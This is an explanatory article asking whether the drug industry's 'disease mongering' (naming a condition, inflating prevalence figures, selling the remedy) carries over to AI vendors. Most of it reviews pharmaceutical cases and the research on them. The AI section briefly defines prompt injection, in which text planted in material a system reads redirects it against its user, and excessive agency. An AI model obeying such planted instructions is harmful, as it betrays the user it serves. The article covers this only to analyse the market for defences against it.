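# Disease mongering and AI vendors: does the drug industry's pattern of defining a condition and selling its treatment carry over?

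## What is disease mongering, and how can the comparison with AI be tested?

Disease mongering means widening the boundaries of treatable illness to enlarge the market for treatments. Critics of the drug industry have used the term since the 1990s for campaigns that give a complaint a medical name, present it as common and serious, and point people towards a drug. Some AI companies now do something that looks similar. They name a way in which AI systems fail, publish figures on how often it happens, and sell a product or service to address it. Whether the similarity goes any deeper is an open question, and a company that profits from a problem may still be describing it correctly.

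### Where the term comes from

People complained about disease mongering before it had a name. In a short history of the idea, the Australian journalist Ray Moynihan (2012) traces it back to Dr Knock, a fictional physician of the early twentieth century who builds a thriving practice by turning a village of healthy people into patients, and to Ivan Illich, whose *Limits to Medicine* (1976) argued that the medical establishment was "medicalising" life itself. The name came from the American health writer Lynn Payer's 1992 book *Disease-Mongers*. According to Kirkus Reviews, Payer meant persuading healthy people that they are sick, or slightly ill people that they are very sick. The book blamed doctors, drug companies and insurers, who all appear in its subtitle, as well as medical writers who hyped diseases to get into print, and researchers and disease-fighting organisations competing for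 money.

Ten years later, in the BMJ article *Selling sickness*, Moynihan, Heath and Henry (2002) defined disease mongering as "widening the boundaries of treatable illness" to gain more customers for those who sell or provide the treatment. They shared Payer's suspicion but focused mainly on drug companies that sponsor the definition of a disease and then promote the disease to doctors and the public, a process they called "the corporate construction of disease".

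The definition changed little after that. In a *PLoS Medicine* theme issue on the subject, *The Fight against Disease Mongering* (Moynihan and Henry, 2006) described the practice as selling sickness by widening what counts as illness, which enlarges the market for treatment. In the same issue, *Giving Legs to Restless Legs* (Woloshin and Schwartz, 2006) attributed it to drug companies "or others with similar financial interests". That phrase matters for the comparison with AI because it ties the concept to a way of making money, not to a type of product. Later medical writers have applied the term beyond drug companies. *Causes and consequences of quack medicine in health care*, a review of the literature on quackery, counts device makers, insurance companies, and some doctors and patient groups among the disease mongers.

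### What the term does not cover

Medicalisation is a broader notion than disease mongering. *How to distinguish medicalization from over-medicalization?* (Kaczmarek, 2018) adopts the sociologist Peter Conrad's account, in which people medicalise something when they define it in medical terms, describe it in medical language, understand it within a medical framework or treat it with medical means. Medicalisation does not require anyone to be selling anything, and it can be good, as when a person with an acute mental disorder goes to a psychiatric hospital instead of undergoing an exorcism, which is Kaczmarek's example.

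Overdiagnosis means correctly detecting a condition that would never have caused harm. *Managing the moral expansion of medicine* distinguishes it from medicalisation, which covers ordinary experiences such as grief, whereas overdiagnosis covers things the patient does not experience at all, such as some very early abnormal growths in the breast. Overdiagnosis does not require a dishonest seller. *Addressing the overuse-underuse paradox in healthcare* describes how it can reinforce itself. A more accurate test finds more cases and milder ones. Mild cases do well after treatment, so the results look better, which encourages people to build an even more sensitive test. The only outcome may be more treatment of people who did not need it.

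Ordinary advertising is the third practice that resembles disease mongering. A painkiller advertisement addresses people who already know they have a headache, while an awareness campaign tries to influence whether people think they have a condition, and may never name its sponsor's product. Mintzes (2006), in *Disease Mongering in Drug Promotion*, reported that only the United States and New Zealand allowed full advertising of prescription drugs to the public. In many other countries, companies increasingly ran unbranded advertisements about a disease, often advising people to see a doctor.

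### Why nobody has an agreed test for it

Moynihan and Henry conceded in 2006 that an adequate working definition of disease mongering "remains elusive". They wanted an operational definition, a rule that would let two observers classify the same campaigns the same way, and they gave reasons why they could not supply one. Most conditions make some people severely ill, and publicity may bring those people to treatment that benefits them greatly. Industry-funded awareness work on HIV/AIDS, they wrote, "has surely been valuable". Observers also disagree about the same campaign. A professional body with an industry tie (a financial link to a company that gains) sees education about an underdiagnosed disease, while activists without such money see a crude attempt to build a market.

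The comparison is even harder to test because all the standard definitions depend on the purpose of widening a condition, which is difficult to observe from outside. Moynihan and Henry accepted that a doctor or a patient group inside a campaign may care only about patients, and that a company's own research staff may share the critics' doubts. They also wrote that their beliefs, like those of their opponents, rested "more on opinion than evidence". Six years later, Moynihan still found the concept hard to define in a way researchers could measure. He added a caveat that applies to every case, which is that criticising how someone defines or promotes a condition "in no way implies that the target condition does not exist".

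One reply came from a doctor who fitted the description. In *Confessions of a Disease Monger*, Phelps (2006) describes taking drug company money to teach primary care doctors to recognise bipolar disorder, and using it to subsidise care for patients with little money or no insurance. Hundreds of readers of Phelps's website had written to thank Phelps for explaining the milder bipolar II, and Phelps could recall none who complained of being misled. Phelps added that Moynihan, too, had a new book to sell. The letters are weak evidence, since people who wrongly took on the label would have little reason to know it. But the point about the book is fair, because if a financial interest were enough to discredit a claim about illness, it would also discredit the claims of some critics.

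### The five-part pattern

A checklist can at least make the comparison explicit. Woloshin and Schwartz built a short one for checking whether newspaper stories exaggerate how common a disease is, encourage more diagnosis, and suggest that every case needs treatment. Judging sellers requires a somewhat different list. The five parts below all come from the medical texts, but the arrangement is original to this reference, and no medical body has endorsed it.

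1. A new name or a wider boundary. Woloshin and Schwartz describe two routes. Either people come to label normal experiences as pathological, or the definition of a disease grows to take in earlier, milder and symptom-free forms, as when doctors treat high cholesterol as a disease in itself. The AI counterpart is a newly coined type of failure, or an old one stretched over milder incidents.
2. Seller-backed figures. Moynihan and Henry describe alliances that lend credence to inflated estimates of how many people have a condition, and Mintzes puts inflated rates on a list of the forms disease mongering takes. This part of the pattern asks only who produced or paid for the number. Whether the number is too high needs a separate check.
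3. A campaign with allied experts. The 2002 article describes informal alliances of drug company staff, doctors and consumer groups; the 2006 one adds public relations firms.
4. A product for sale. Without one there may be exaggeration, but there is no market to enlarge.
5. Silence about alternatives and costs. Moynihan and colleagues observed that campaigns tend to play down or ignore the chance that a problem will pass by itself, or that people can cope with it unaided. In AI the neglected alternative might be something free and dull, such as giving a system fewer permissions.

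The literature sets no number of parts at which marketing becomes disease mongering. Some parts are also stronger evidence than others. The fourth, having a product for sale, does very little to distinguish disease mongering from other marketing, because almost any company has one. The fifth, leaving out the cheap alternative, is stronger evidence because a seller has to choose to do it.

### The net-harm test

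A company with an effective remedy for a real and neglected problem would also do most of what is on that list. It would name the problem, measure it, recruit experts to talk about it and charge for the remedy. Like advertisers generally, it might say little about its rivals' remedies. The pattern alone therefore cannot separate disease mongering from honest marketing. A second test has to examine whether widening the definition brings in cases for which the remedy costs more than it saves.

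For any one case, let *p* be the chance that it would have caused harm if left alone, *L* the size of that harm, *e* the share of it that the remedy prevents, and *c* everything the remedy costs, side effects included. The remedy does net harm when

*c* > *p* × *e* × *L*.

An overdiagnosed case would never have caused harm, so treating it has no benefit, and any harm or expense from the treatment is a loss. Usually nobody can tell in advance which cases are overdiagnosed, so the test has to be applied to groups.

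The group that matters is the people added by the wider definition, because an average over all patients can hide harm to them. If a drug greatly helps the severely ill, the average may look good even when everyone added by the new definition is worse off. Woloshin and Schwartz say that people with mild symptoms have little to gain from treatment and that it may do them more harm than good. Mintzes quotes the 2002 definition but examines only one part of what it covers, company-funded efforts to expand a drug's pool of patients "when no benefit in terms of reduced morbidity is likely" (morbidity means illness). Keeping the pattern separate from the test lets one record what a seller did before knowing whether it hurt anyone, which may take years to find out in AI.

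A thought experiment by Kaczmarek shows how much the case against a new diagnosis depends on the remedy. In it, psychiatrists add a "highway menace syndrome" to their manual, for people prone to aggressive driving, and a company with a drug for it promotes the syndrome heavily. The problem is real, because these drivers are more likely to cause crashes. If the drug has serious side effects, and law enforcement and education can deal with dangerous drivers without it, Kaczmarek considers the new diagnosis a mistake. If the pill is perfectly safe and prevents more crashes than anything else, the objection loses much of its force, even though the company's commercial interest is the same.

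### What the terms mean in AI, and who is selling

The AI counterpart of a diagnosis is a failure category, which is a named type of AI error, misuse or harm. One example is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an AI system reads, such as a web page, and the system follows that person's instructions instead of its user's. Another is excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more permissions or independence than its task needs. Names like these let engineers count and compare incidents, and they give buyers something to buy protection against.

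A detection tool is software sold to flag a category of failure, such as AI-written text or a malicious instruction. It can raise a false alarm by flagging something innocent. It can also correctly flag a planted instruction that could never have done damage because the AI system reading it could not send, buy or delete anything. This second case is the closest to overdiagnosis, and it is harder to notice than a false alarm because the tool identified the instruction correctly.

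Three kinds of business sell against AI failures, and the comparison may fit each of them differently:

- Developers build the AI models themselves; OpenAI and Anthropic are examples. Their position has no close parallel in the standard account of disease mongering, where the company selling the drug did not make the patient ill. A developer that sells protection may be selling it against faults in its own product. It also knows more about those faults than anyone else.
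- Third-party vendors sell protection, testing or training for AI problems but do not build the leading models. They stand closest to the drug company: the condition exists independently of them, and their sales depend on how many customers believe they have it.
- Consultancies and coaching firms sell advice and instruction. They resemble the doctors on Payer's list more than the manufacturers, and what they sell is harder to put through anything like a drug trial.

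As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that applies the concept of disease mongering to any of these businesses. The existing criticism makes a looser argument about fear. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) treats public anxiety about AI as a moral panic, an outcry far out of proportion to the objective harm, and argues that the industry elites who commercialise the technology actively cultivate that panic. The critics in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* think that talk of apocalypse lifts share prices and distracts from harm already under way. One of them, Emily Bender, spoke of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", a phrase that Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) repeats. These criticisms concern alarm over AI in general and do not link a particular named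 failure to a particular remedy on sale, so they are relevant to the campaign in the five-part pattern but hardly at all to the other four parts.

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) has the opposite gap. It argues against the label "AI psychosis" for the mental disturbances that some people develop after intensive chatbot use. The label implies a cause that nobody has yet established, and sensational reporting may lead people to class more experiences as pathological. That is boundary-widening in the strict sense, but the paper attributes it to loose terms and the press, not to any seller. The most explicit link to drug marketing comes from a blog, Prepare for AI, which lists pharmaceutical marketing and cybersecurity sales among the fields where people amplify a threat to hurry a decision. The blog makes this comparison only in passing, but cybersecurity is another possible model for how AI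 protection gets sold.

On the companion website to If Anyone Builds It, a book that treats the danger from advanced AI as real, *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* argues that people cannot find out whether AI research is on course to kill everyone by debating the schemes of corporate executives. The same reasoning applies to less serious failures. Whether prompt injection is common, and whether a given filter stops it at a tolerable cost, are questions about software that cannot be settled by looking at a vendor's balance sheet. A buyer can still use the balance sheet to decide whose figures to check first.

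## How have drug companies built markets around diagnoses?

The standard method has five steps. A company chooses a condition its drug might treat, and renames it if the old name sounds trivial or embarrassing. It then publishes a high estimate of how many people are affected, or pays someone else to publish one. Next it recruits specialists and patient groups, runs an awareness campaign, and finally launches the drug.

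The drug comes last partly because a company may not promote it before a regulator approves it, while no rule stops the company from promoting the disease, as Meixel, Yanchar and Fugh-Berman (2015) point out in *Hypoactive sexual desire disorder*. A firm that expects approval in a few years can spend that time persuading doctors that they are missing cases. Many companies, though, join the sequence halfway, because they already have a drug and are looking for something else it could treat.

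### Condition branding

Marketers call the early steps condition branding, which means shaping the name and image of a disorder so that a product fits it. Vince Parry, who sold this service as chief branding officer of InChord, described it frankly in *The art of branding a condition* (2003). The article appeared in a magazine for drug marketers, who were InChord's potential clients. Parry told them that branding means "giving customers a new way to think about things", and that drug companies had begun to brand the illness as well as the pill. Done properly, he said, this gave a company's brand managers and doctors the same story about a problem and its solution.

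Parry's oldest example is Listerine. In the 1920s Warner-Lambert took unpleasant breath, called it "halitosis", and ran advertisements that blamed it for stalled careers and divorces. Sales rose from $100,000 to $4 million within six years. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Profitably Inventing New Diseases* (2003), a consumer newsletter's hostile summary of the article, sets out the three strategies that Parry recommended to modern companies:

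- Make an existing condition seem more important. Glaxo had sold Zantac for ulcers, a limited market, and wanted to sell it for heartburn under the name gastro-oesophageal reflux disease, which patients could treat for years. The company founded a Glaxo Institute for Digestive Health, involved the American College of Gastroenterology, and ran a publicity effort called "Heartburn Across America". Sales peaked at $2 billion.
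- Redefine a condition to reduce its stigma. Pfizer promoted "erectile dysfunction" in place of "impotence" when it sold Viagra.
- Develop a new condition for an unmet market need. Panic disorder entered the American psychiatric manual, the DSM, in 1980. Upjohn, which made Xanax, paid for research, speaking tours and a three-day conference at the National Institute of Mental Health. The institute then published a consensus on how to diagnose the disorder, and Upjohn got the first drug approved for it.

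Only the first of Parry's stories, about halitosis, concerns something nearly harmless. Heartburn can hurt a good deal, and panic attacks are frightening whatever they are called. Parry also had a reason to credit branding with sales that might have come anyway because the drug was useful. The article claims that the incidence of panic disorder rose a thousandfold after the DSM recognised it, but a large part of that rise must come from doctors starting to use the label, since they could hardly have recorded many cases under it before.

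Other marketers have defended the practice as education. *Building Strong Condition Brands*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that product advertising tells people about a solution but not the problem, and that people who do not recognise their symptoms are less likely to see a doctor. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Branding Disease* adds that branding can draw attention to little-known conditions and improve how people see them. *Shaping diseases*, from the French drug bulletin Prescrire, instead describes the aim as tying a brand name as closely as possible to a health condition. The same campaign can do both, since a person may learn something accurate about heartburn and also come to believe that Zantac is the way to treat it.

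### Irritable bowel syndrome and alosetron

Irritable bowel syndrome causes recurring abdominal pain and disturbed bowel habits. It makes some people miserable but is a mild nuisance for many others. The 2002 BMJ article by Moynihan, Heath and Henry drew on a confidential draft plan, leaked from a medical communications firm, for marketing the syndrome in Australia to prepare for GlaxoSmithKline's drug alosetron. The firm wanted doctors and the public to see the syndrome as a "credible, common and concrete disease".

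Each of those adjectives matches a step in the method. Specialists make a condition seem credible, a prevalence figure makes it seem common, and a firm definition makes it seem concrete. The draft covered three years of "medical education" and proposed an advisory board of leading specialists, who would advise the sponsor and lend their names to the material.

This draft is unusually good evidence of the campaign's purpose, because the people planning it wrote down the perception they hoped to create and the drug it would help to sell. Critics normally have to infer a company's intentions from its actions. The draft is much weaker evidence of the campaign's effect, because it cannot show how much of the programme anyone carried out or whether any doctor changed a diagnosis because of it.

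In *Alosetron for irritable bowel syndrome*, a letter to the Lancet, Barbehenn, Lurie and Wolfe (2000) compared a published trial of alosetron with a review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They objected that the published graphs greatly exaggerated the drug's effect. Moynihan (2002), in *Alosetron*, reported that senior FDA advisers expected more deaths if the company relaunched the drug.

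### Social anxiety disorder and paroxetine

Paroxetine, which GlaxoSmithKline sold in America as Paxil, entered a market that already had similar antidepressants. According to Meixel and colleagues, it risked being sidelined as a "me-too" drug. Paxil stood out from the others because it was the first drug approved for social anxiety disorder.

The 2005 book *Selling Sickness* reports that the company claimed social anxiety disorder affected one in eight Americans, according to a review by Alexandra Barratt of the University of Sydney. Estimates using other definitions ranged from below 1% to 4%. The company's figure was about three times the highest of these estimates and more than twelve times the lowest.

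A gap that wide is possible because social anxiety has no clear boundary. Many people dread giving a speech, but far fewer turn down jobs or stop leaving the house. A survey that counts everyone who feels dread will find millions more cases than one that counts only people whose lives are also damaged by it. Some of the difference can also come from innocent choices, since a count of everyone who has ever had a disorder will always exceed a count of those who have it now. A high number is therefore a reason to check the definition behind it, but is not by itself evidence that the company made something up.

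Meixel and colleagues go further and overstate the company's role when they describe the disorder as the condition "previously known as shyness". American psychiatrists had listed social phobia, the older name for the disorder, in 1980, more than a decade before Paxil went on sale in the United States. The more defensible charge is that the company extended an existing diagnosis to milder cases. Moynihan and Henry briefly mention the disorder as one that companies and their allies had presented as widespread, severe and treatable with pills, but the detail is in the investigative journalism they cite.

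### Premenstrual dysphoric disorder and Sarafem

When the patent on its antidepressant Prozac was close to expiring, Eli Lilly began selling the same drug, fluoxetine, as Sarafem, a treatment for premenstrual dysphoric disorder. This is a diagnosis for severe mood symptoms before menstruation. Worst Pills, Best Pills, citing Parry's article, reports that people associated Prozac with mental illness, so Lilly changed the name, made the pill lavender, and advertised to build awareness of the disorder. Parry called this "recasting diagnosis to conform to the new criteria".

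Critics disagree about how much responsibility Lilly bears for the condition. Meixel and colleagues write that the company sponsored its creation. *Worst Pills, Best Pills* describes Lilly as a beneficiary of the fourth edition of the DSM, which named the disorder in 1994. The second claim is easier to support because it requires only the dates and the advertisements. Moynihan and Henry report that some doctors consider the condition a serious psychiatric illness, while others think it does not exist.

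Sarafem was fluoxetine, the same drug as Prozac, sold as a lavender pill. If fluoxetine relieves severe premenstrual distress, it does so under either name, and a woman who would have refused Prozac because of its reputation might have welcomed Sarafem. But according to the newsletter, few people outside the industry knew that the two products were identical. A patient who doesn't know that can't ask for the other one, or realise that she may already have the drug at home. Once Prozac's patent ran out and rivals could sell cheap fluoxetine, the choice of product would also matter to whoever was paying.

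### Female sexual dysfunction

In the three cases so far, the company had a drug that worked at least somewhat. But companies promoted female sexual dysfunction as a condition for years while one candidate drug after another failed.

Tiefer (2006), a psychologist who led a campaign against the diagnosis, recounts its history in *Female Sexual Dysfunction*. The FDA approved Viagra for men in March 1998, and within days journalists were calling for a female version, although it was unclear what the drug would treat. Companies had already begun work on that question. In May 1997 they sponsored an invitation-only meeting of industry staff and sex researchers on Cape Cod, and the introduction to its published papers described a "widespread lack of agreement" about how to define the problem. Many more meetings followed, and HealthDay's *Female Sexual Dysfunction* (2003) reported Ray Moynihan's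 count of eight major conferences in five years, one with 22 company sponsors.

Some people in the industry spoke openly about developing diseases as well as drugs. Darby Stephens, a former research manager at Vivus, which was testing a genital cream for women, told a documentary maker that the company hoped "to expedite the process of drug development and of disease development" (quoted in Moynihan, 2010, *Merging of marketing and medical science*).

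Drug companies had a legitimate use for questionnaires in trials, where they had to decide whom to enrol and how to score improvement, and the FDA encouraged companies to develop them. Pfizer, Bayer, Procter & Gamble and Boehringer Ingelheim all paid for one or helped to write one. The trouble began when such a tool moved beyond research. In 2009 Boehringer announced a screener of five yes-or-no questions with which, it said, doctors who were not experts could diagnose low sexual desire "in a few minutes". Two of the six researchers behind it worked for Boehringer, and the other four had financial ties to the company, as did the editor of the journal that published it.

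The explanation of the disorder also changed with the product. While companies were testing drugs that act on blood flow, the disorder was explained as poor circulation to the genitals. When Procter & Gamble proposed a testosterone patch, the explanation became a hormone deficiency, and when Boehringer was developing flibanserin, a failed antidepressant that acts on brain chemistry, it became a problem in the brain. Tiefer noticed that the label changed too. In 2004 Pfizer gave up on Viagra for women after trials in about 3,000 of them proved inconclusive, and attention shifted from a disorder of arousal to a disorder of desire, which suited the patch better. Before FDA advisers met in June 2010 and voted against flibanserin, Boehringer had hired public relations firms around the world, helped to pay for a documentary, and sponsored a website called SexBrainBody, promoted by a former Playboy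 model turned television celebrity. This early promotion weakens the defence that each drug was testing a different theory, as science is supposed to do.

The campaign also reached doctors, less visibly, through continuing education. In 2010, Meixel and colleagues searched Google for free online courses on "hypoactive sexual desire disorder", the official name for distressingly low desire, and found 14 that counted towards doctors' continuing education. Boehringer had funded all 14, and 12 had at least one author with financial ties to it. The three researchers read every course and agreed on the themes, including that the disorder is common and underdiagnosed, that women may not know they have it, and that the lack of a drug keeps doctors from raising the subject. One course said that a woman content with her own sex life could still qualify for the diagnosis if her husband was unhappy about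 it. The researchers had no comparison group of independently funded courses, and they coded the themes themselves with a clear view of what they expected to find, though the funding findings come from disclosures and don't depend on their interpretation.

### How seven questions produced 43%

*Sexual dysfunction in the United States* (Laumann, Paik and Rosen, 1999) reported sexual dysfunction in 43% of 1,749 women and 31% of 1,410 men aged 18 to 59. These figures, the most famous in the history of disease mongering, came from a national survey rather than a drug company. The survey was carried out in 1992, six years before Viagra went on sale.

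Skeptic's *Are You in the 43 Percent?* gives the wording. Interviewers asked whether, in the past 12 months, there had "ever been a period of several months or more" when the person had any of seven problems. For women these were:

- lacking interest in sex
- being unable to reach orgasm
- reaching orgasm too quickly
- pain during intercourse
- not finding sex pleasurable
- anxiety about performance
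- trouble becoming lubricated

Laumann confirmed to HealthDay that the researchers classed any woman who answered yes even once as having sexual dysfunction. They had no clinical examination, and the question did not cover whether the problem bothered her or what else was happening in her life. A woman who lost interest in sex for a few months after having a baby counted the same as a woman who had been in pain for years.

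Counting every woman who reports at least one of the seven problems can produce a total in the forties even if each problem is fairly unusual. If each affected only 8% of women, and having one made a woman no more likely to have another, the share with at least one would be 1 − 0.92⁷, or about 44%. This is only an illustration, because the real problems were not equally common and they overlap.

Reporters then exaggerated the finding. CBS News' *Study: Sex Woes Plague U.S.* turned problems experienced for "several months" in the past year into something women "regularly" experience. In the same article, Laumann suggested that the findings helped to explain the enormous response to Viagra. By 2003 Laumann was telling HealthDay that the condition was "a dysfunction, not a disease", like needing reading glasses, and that periods of it are a normal part of life. That view is sensible but hard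 to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, which called sexual dysfunction "an important public health concern".

Meixel and colleagues wrongly call the 1999 study industry-funded. Laumann said that the federal government and a philanthropic organisation paid for it, and Moynihan, a critic of the figure, agreed that industry had not. Pfizer had, however, paid Laumann and Rosen to review data from its Viagra trials. They told the journal, which failed to print it, according to California Healthline's *JAMA: Dysfunction Study Authors Paid by Pfizer*. Companies therefore used a figure that suited them but came from a study they had not funded.

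Drug companies later paid for their own surveys. Pfizer funded a survey of almost 30,000 people, published in 2005, in which 40% of women in South East Asia reported failing to reach orgasm. Laumann led that survey too, and told Moynihan that "it was a marketing effort". The figures fell sharply when Moynihan counted only women who had the problem frequently. Procter & Gamble, which was promoting its testosterone patch, sponsored a 2006 study that found low-desire disorder in one in ten postmenopausal women. Most of the study's authors worked for the company.

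Boehringer paid for a larger survey, *Sexual problems and distress in United States women* (2008), which covered 31,581 women. It found some sexual problem in 43.1% of them, almost exactly Laumann's number, but distress about sex in only 22.2%. That difference is one of the better reasons to distrust the headline figure.

Researchers elsewhere have also found that figures for low sexual desire depend on how it is defined. *Psychological Treatment of Low Sexual Desire in Women*, the plan for a trial of online therapy, collects British figures. *Decreased sexual desire and distress symptoms*, a 2026 study, surveyed women in Chinese cities.

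| Women surveyed | Loosest count | Tighter count | Tightest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2008 | 43.1% report any sexual problem | 22.2% report distress about sex | not given |
| Britain | 34.2% report low desire | 6.5% report low desire or arousal once researchers apply the DSM's morbidity criteria | 0.6% meet the full psychiatric diagnosis |
| Chinese cities, 2026 | 40.2% feel bothered by reduced desire | 18.8% feel dissatisfied with their desire | 5.7% are at high risk on stricter screening |

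British estimates range from about one woman in three to one in 170. Researchers have not settled on a number since. *Prevalence and correlates of female sexual dysfunction and sexual distress*, a 2025 review, found estimates from 20.6% to 95.0% across 18 studies of women of reproductive age. Anyone selling a treatment can pick a published figure from that range.

The women counted in the 0.6%, or the 5.7%, may still need help. In Live Science's *Drug Companies Hype 'Female Sexual Dysfunction,' Author Claims*, Sandy Goldbeck-Wood, a British specialist in psychosexual medicine, countered Moynihan by saying that women who have struggled to ask for help will not welcome the advice that others should leave them alone. The sellers eventually got a drug to market. A small company, Sprout, bought flibanserin from Boehringer, and after the FDA rejected the drug for a second time in 2013, Sprout persuaded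 women's groups and members of Congress to complain that the agency was sexist. By 2017 flibanserin was on sale, with advertisements arguing that it was unfair for men to have so many drugs and women none. According to its own website, the benefit was about half an extra satisfying sexual event a month.

### How newspapers covered restless legs

Drug companies can spend less on an awareness campaign when journalists spread its message. Woloshin and Schwartz examined how far journalists did this for restless legs syndrome, an urge to move the legs that comes on at rest, mostly at night, and eases with movement. GlaxoSmithKline began promoting awareness of the syndrome in 2003 with press releases about early trials of ropinirole, a drug already approved for Parkinson's disease. Two months later, the company announced the results of an unpublished survey it had paid for, under a headline about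 a "common yet under recognized disorder". The FDA approved ropinirole for restless legs in 2005.

Woloshin and Schwartz searched two databases of major newspapers for articles published between November 2003 and November 2005 that contained the phrase "restless legs", and found 187. They excluded articles on other subjects, advice columns, support group notices and pieces that mentioned the syndrome only in passing, which left 33. They coded each one against their checklist for exaggerated prevalence, calls for more diagnosis and calls to treat everyone.

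Almost two-thirds of the 33 articles gave a prevalence figure, most often 12 million Americans or one adult in ten. No reporter questioned it. The one-in-ten figure came from a study that used a single question instead of the four standard diagnostic criteria, so it counted people with leg cramps or diabetic nerve damage. In a larger survey, 7% of people met all four criteria. Only 2.7% had moderately or severely distressing symptoms at least twice a week, the group Woloshin and Schwartz thought might need medication. They suspected that even this figure was too high, because people with leg symptoms are more likely to agree to answer questions about them.

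More than 40% of the articles about restless legs syndrome told the story of someone with severe symptoms, and none described anyone whose symptoms caused little trouble. About half reported that doctors miss the condition, and a quarter encouraged readers to diagnose themselves. None mentioned the possibility of overdiagnosis. A fifth referred readers to the "nonprofit" Restless Legs Foundation, but none disclosed that GlaxoSmithKline heavily subsidised it.

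Fifteen articles named ropinirole. Five of those mentioned side effects, and one reporter gave a number for the benefit. A third of all the articles used or quoted miracle language. The drug's label showed a more modest benefit. In a 12-week American trial, 73% of patients responded to ropinirole and 57% to a placebo, so about 16 of every 100 people who took the drug improved who would not have improved on the placebo. Nausea affected 40% on the drug and 8% on the placebo, which is 32 extra cases per 100 people.

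Woloshin and Schwartz looked at coverage of a single campaign and did not compare it with coverage of an illness that nobody was promoting. Reporters might be just as credulous about such an illness. The study shows that reporters repeated figures favourable to the company and almost never checked them, but it cannot show that the company's press releases caused the tone of the articles.

### Which parts of the pattern are on record

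The table below applies the five-part pattern to each case. "Documented" means the evidence is a company's own material or statement, a disclosure of funding, or a count that others could repeat. "Inferred" means that critics have concluded it from what happened, or that it seems likely from the rest of the case.

| Case | New name or wider boundary | Seller-backed figures | Campaign with allied experts | Product for sale | Silence about alternatives and costs |
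|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritable bowel syndrome, alosetron | Documented, as a plan | Inferred | Documented, as a plan | Documented | Inferred |
| Social anxiety disorder, paroxetine | Inferred from the gap between estimates | Documented, at second hand | Inferred from critics' brief accounts | Documented | Inferred |
| Premenstrual dysphoric disorder, Sarafem | New name documented; Lilly's part in creating it inferred | Neither | Advertising documented; allied experts inferred | Documented | Inferred from how few people knew it was Prozac |
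| Female sexual dysfunction, several drugs | Documented | Documented for later surveys, not for the 43% | Documented | Documented, after long delay | Inferred, with evidence against it |
| Restless legs syndrome, ropinirole | Inferred from the one-question estimate | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented for newspapers, inferred for the company |

The last column has the weakest evidence, although it is the most telling. To show that a campaign left something out, someone has to collect all of it and record what is missing, and few people have tried. Those who have did not always find what the pattern predicts. For example, Pfizer funded a half-day course for American hospitals which claimed that up to 63% of women had sexual dysfunction, even higher than the notorious figure, but the course also told doctors that behavioural therapy might help.

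## Have these campaigns harmed patients or helped them?

These campaigns have probably both harmed and helped patients, though nobody can say in what proportion. In the best experiment on the subject, actors posed as patients, and some asked for an advertised drug. Asking led to better care for those portraying serious depression, but also to many more prescriptions for those portraying patients who may not have needed one. Because the patients were actors, the experiment could not show whether asking improved anyone's health.

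### What doctors did when actors asked for Paxil

The drug was Paxil, GlaxoSmithKline's brand of paroxetine. For *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (2005), Kravitz, Epstein, Feldman and colleagues recruited 152 family doctors and general internists in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester, New York. Over the following year, actors made 298 unannounced visits to these doctors. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of a later analysis of the recordings, the 18 actors all played insured, middle-aged white women who also had back or wrist pain.

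Each doctor was due to see two actors, one portraying major depression and the other adjustment disorder, a temporary low mood brought on by circumstances. Antidepressants are of doubtful value for adjustment disorder. The researchers randomly assigned each visit one of three scripts, in which the actor asked for Paxil by name, asked about antidepressants without naming one, or asked for nothing.

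| What the actor asked for | Major depression: given an antidepressant | Major depression: given minimally acceptable care | Adjustment disorder: given an antidepressant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxil by name | 53% | 90% | 55% |
| An antidepressant in general | 76% | 98% | 39% |
| Nothing | 31% | 56% | 10% |

The bottom row suggests that doctors often manage depression poorly without prompting. When actors playing depressed patients asked for nothing, nearly half did not get even minimally acceptable care. The researchers had set that standard low, since an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health specialist or a follow-up appointment within two weeks would each have met it.

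A prescription alone counted as acceptable care, so extra prescribing raised the care figure automatically. After a general request, prescribing rose by 45 percentage points and acceptable care by 42, so the extra prescriptions can account for the entire improvement. There is separate evidence that doctors also paid closer attention. *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (DeGier, 2006) describes a follow-up study in which patients who raised antidepressants in general terms got a more thorough evaluation than those who named a brand or asked for nothing. Doctors were also more likely to screen them for suicidal thoughts.

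Naming the brand shifted the extra prescriptions towards patients who needed them less. Compared with making no request, asking for Paxil added 22 prescriptions per 100 visits for major depression and 45 per 100 for adjustment disorder, while a general request added 45 and 29. In California Healthline's *Prescriptions More Likely When Patients Mention Specific Drugs From Advertisements, Study Finds*, Kravitz said that care for both conditions was best when actors mentioned antidepressants without naming one. This gives some support to unbranded awareness campaigns, which are more likely to prompt a general request, although such requests still almost quadrupled prescribing for adjustment disorder.

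The company benefits more when patients ask for its drug by name. MDedge's *Policy practice* reports that 27% of the actors portraying depression who asked for Paxil by name were prescribed it, compared with 3% of those who asked for medication in general terms. Among actors portraying adjustment disorder, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, two-thirds of the prescriptions written after a request for Paxil were for Paxil, and no actor who made no request received it.

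Requests also changed doctors' diagnoses. The US National Institute of Mental Health, in *Actor patients requests for medications boost prescribing for depression*, reports that doctors considered and recorded a mental health diagnosis in 88% of depression visits with a request and 65% of those without. For adjustment disorder, the figures were 50% and 18%. Whether the second increase was an improvement depends on whether doctors recorded "adjustment disorder", which would have been correct, or "depression", which would not.

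Doctors refused 36% of patients' requests in depression visits and 53% in adjustment disorder visits, so they exercised some judgement, though not enough.

The experiment has some common weaknesses, since between 53% and 61% of the doctors invited agreed to take part, and doctors suspected an actor in 13% of visits. A bigger limitation is that it tested the effect of requests, not advertising. An advertisement has to persuade someone to see a doctor and make a request, whereas the actors were following a script.

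### What later studies add

Becker and Midoun (2016), in *Effects of Direct-To-Consumer Advertising*, searched for American studies that covered psychiatric drugs and recorded what patients and doctors did at the visit. They found four among 989 search results, and only the Paxil experiment was randomised. In the other three, between 2.6% and 9% of real patients asked for an advertised drug. Surveys that rely on people's memories had produced figures from 22% to 72%.

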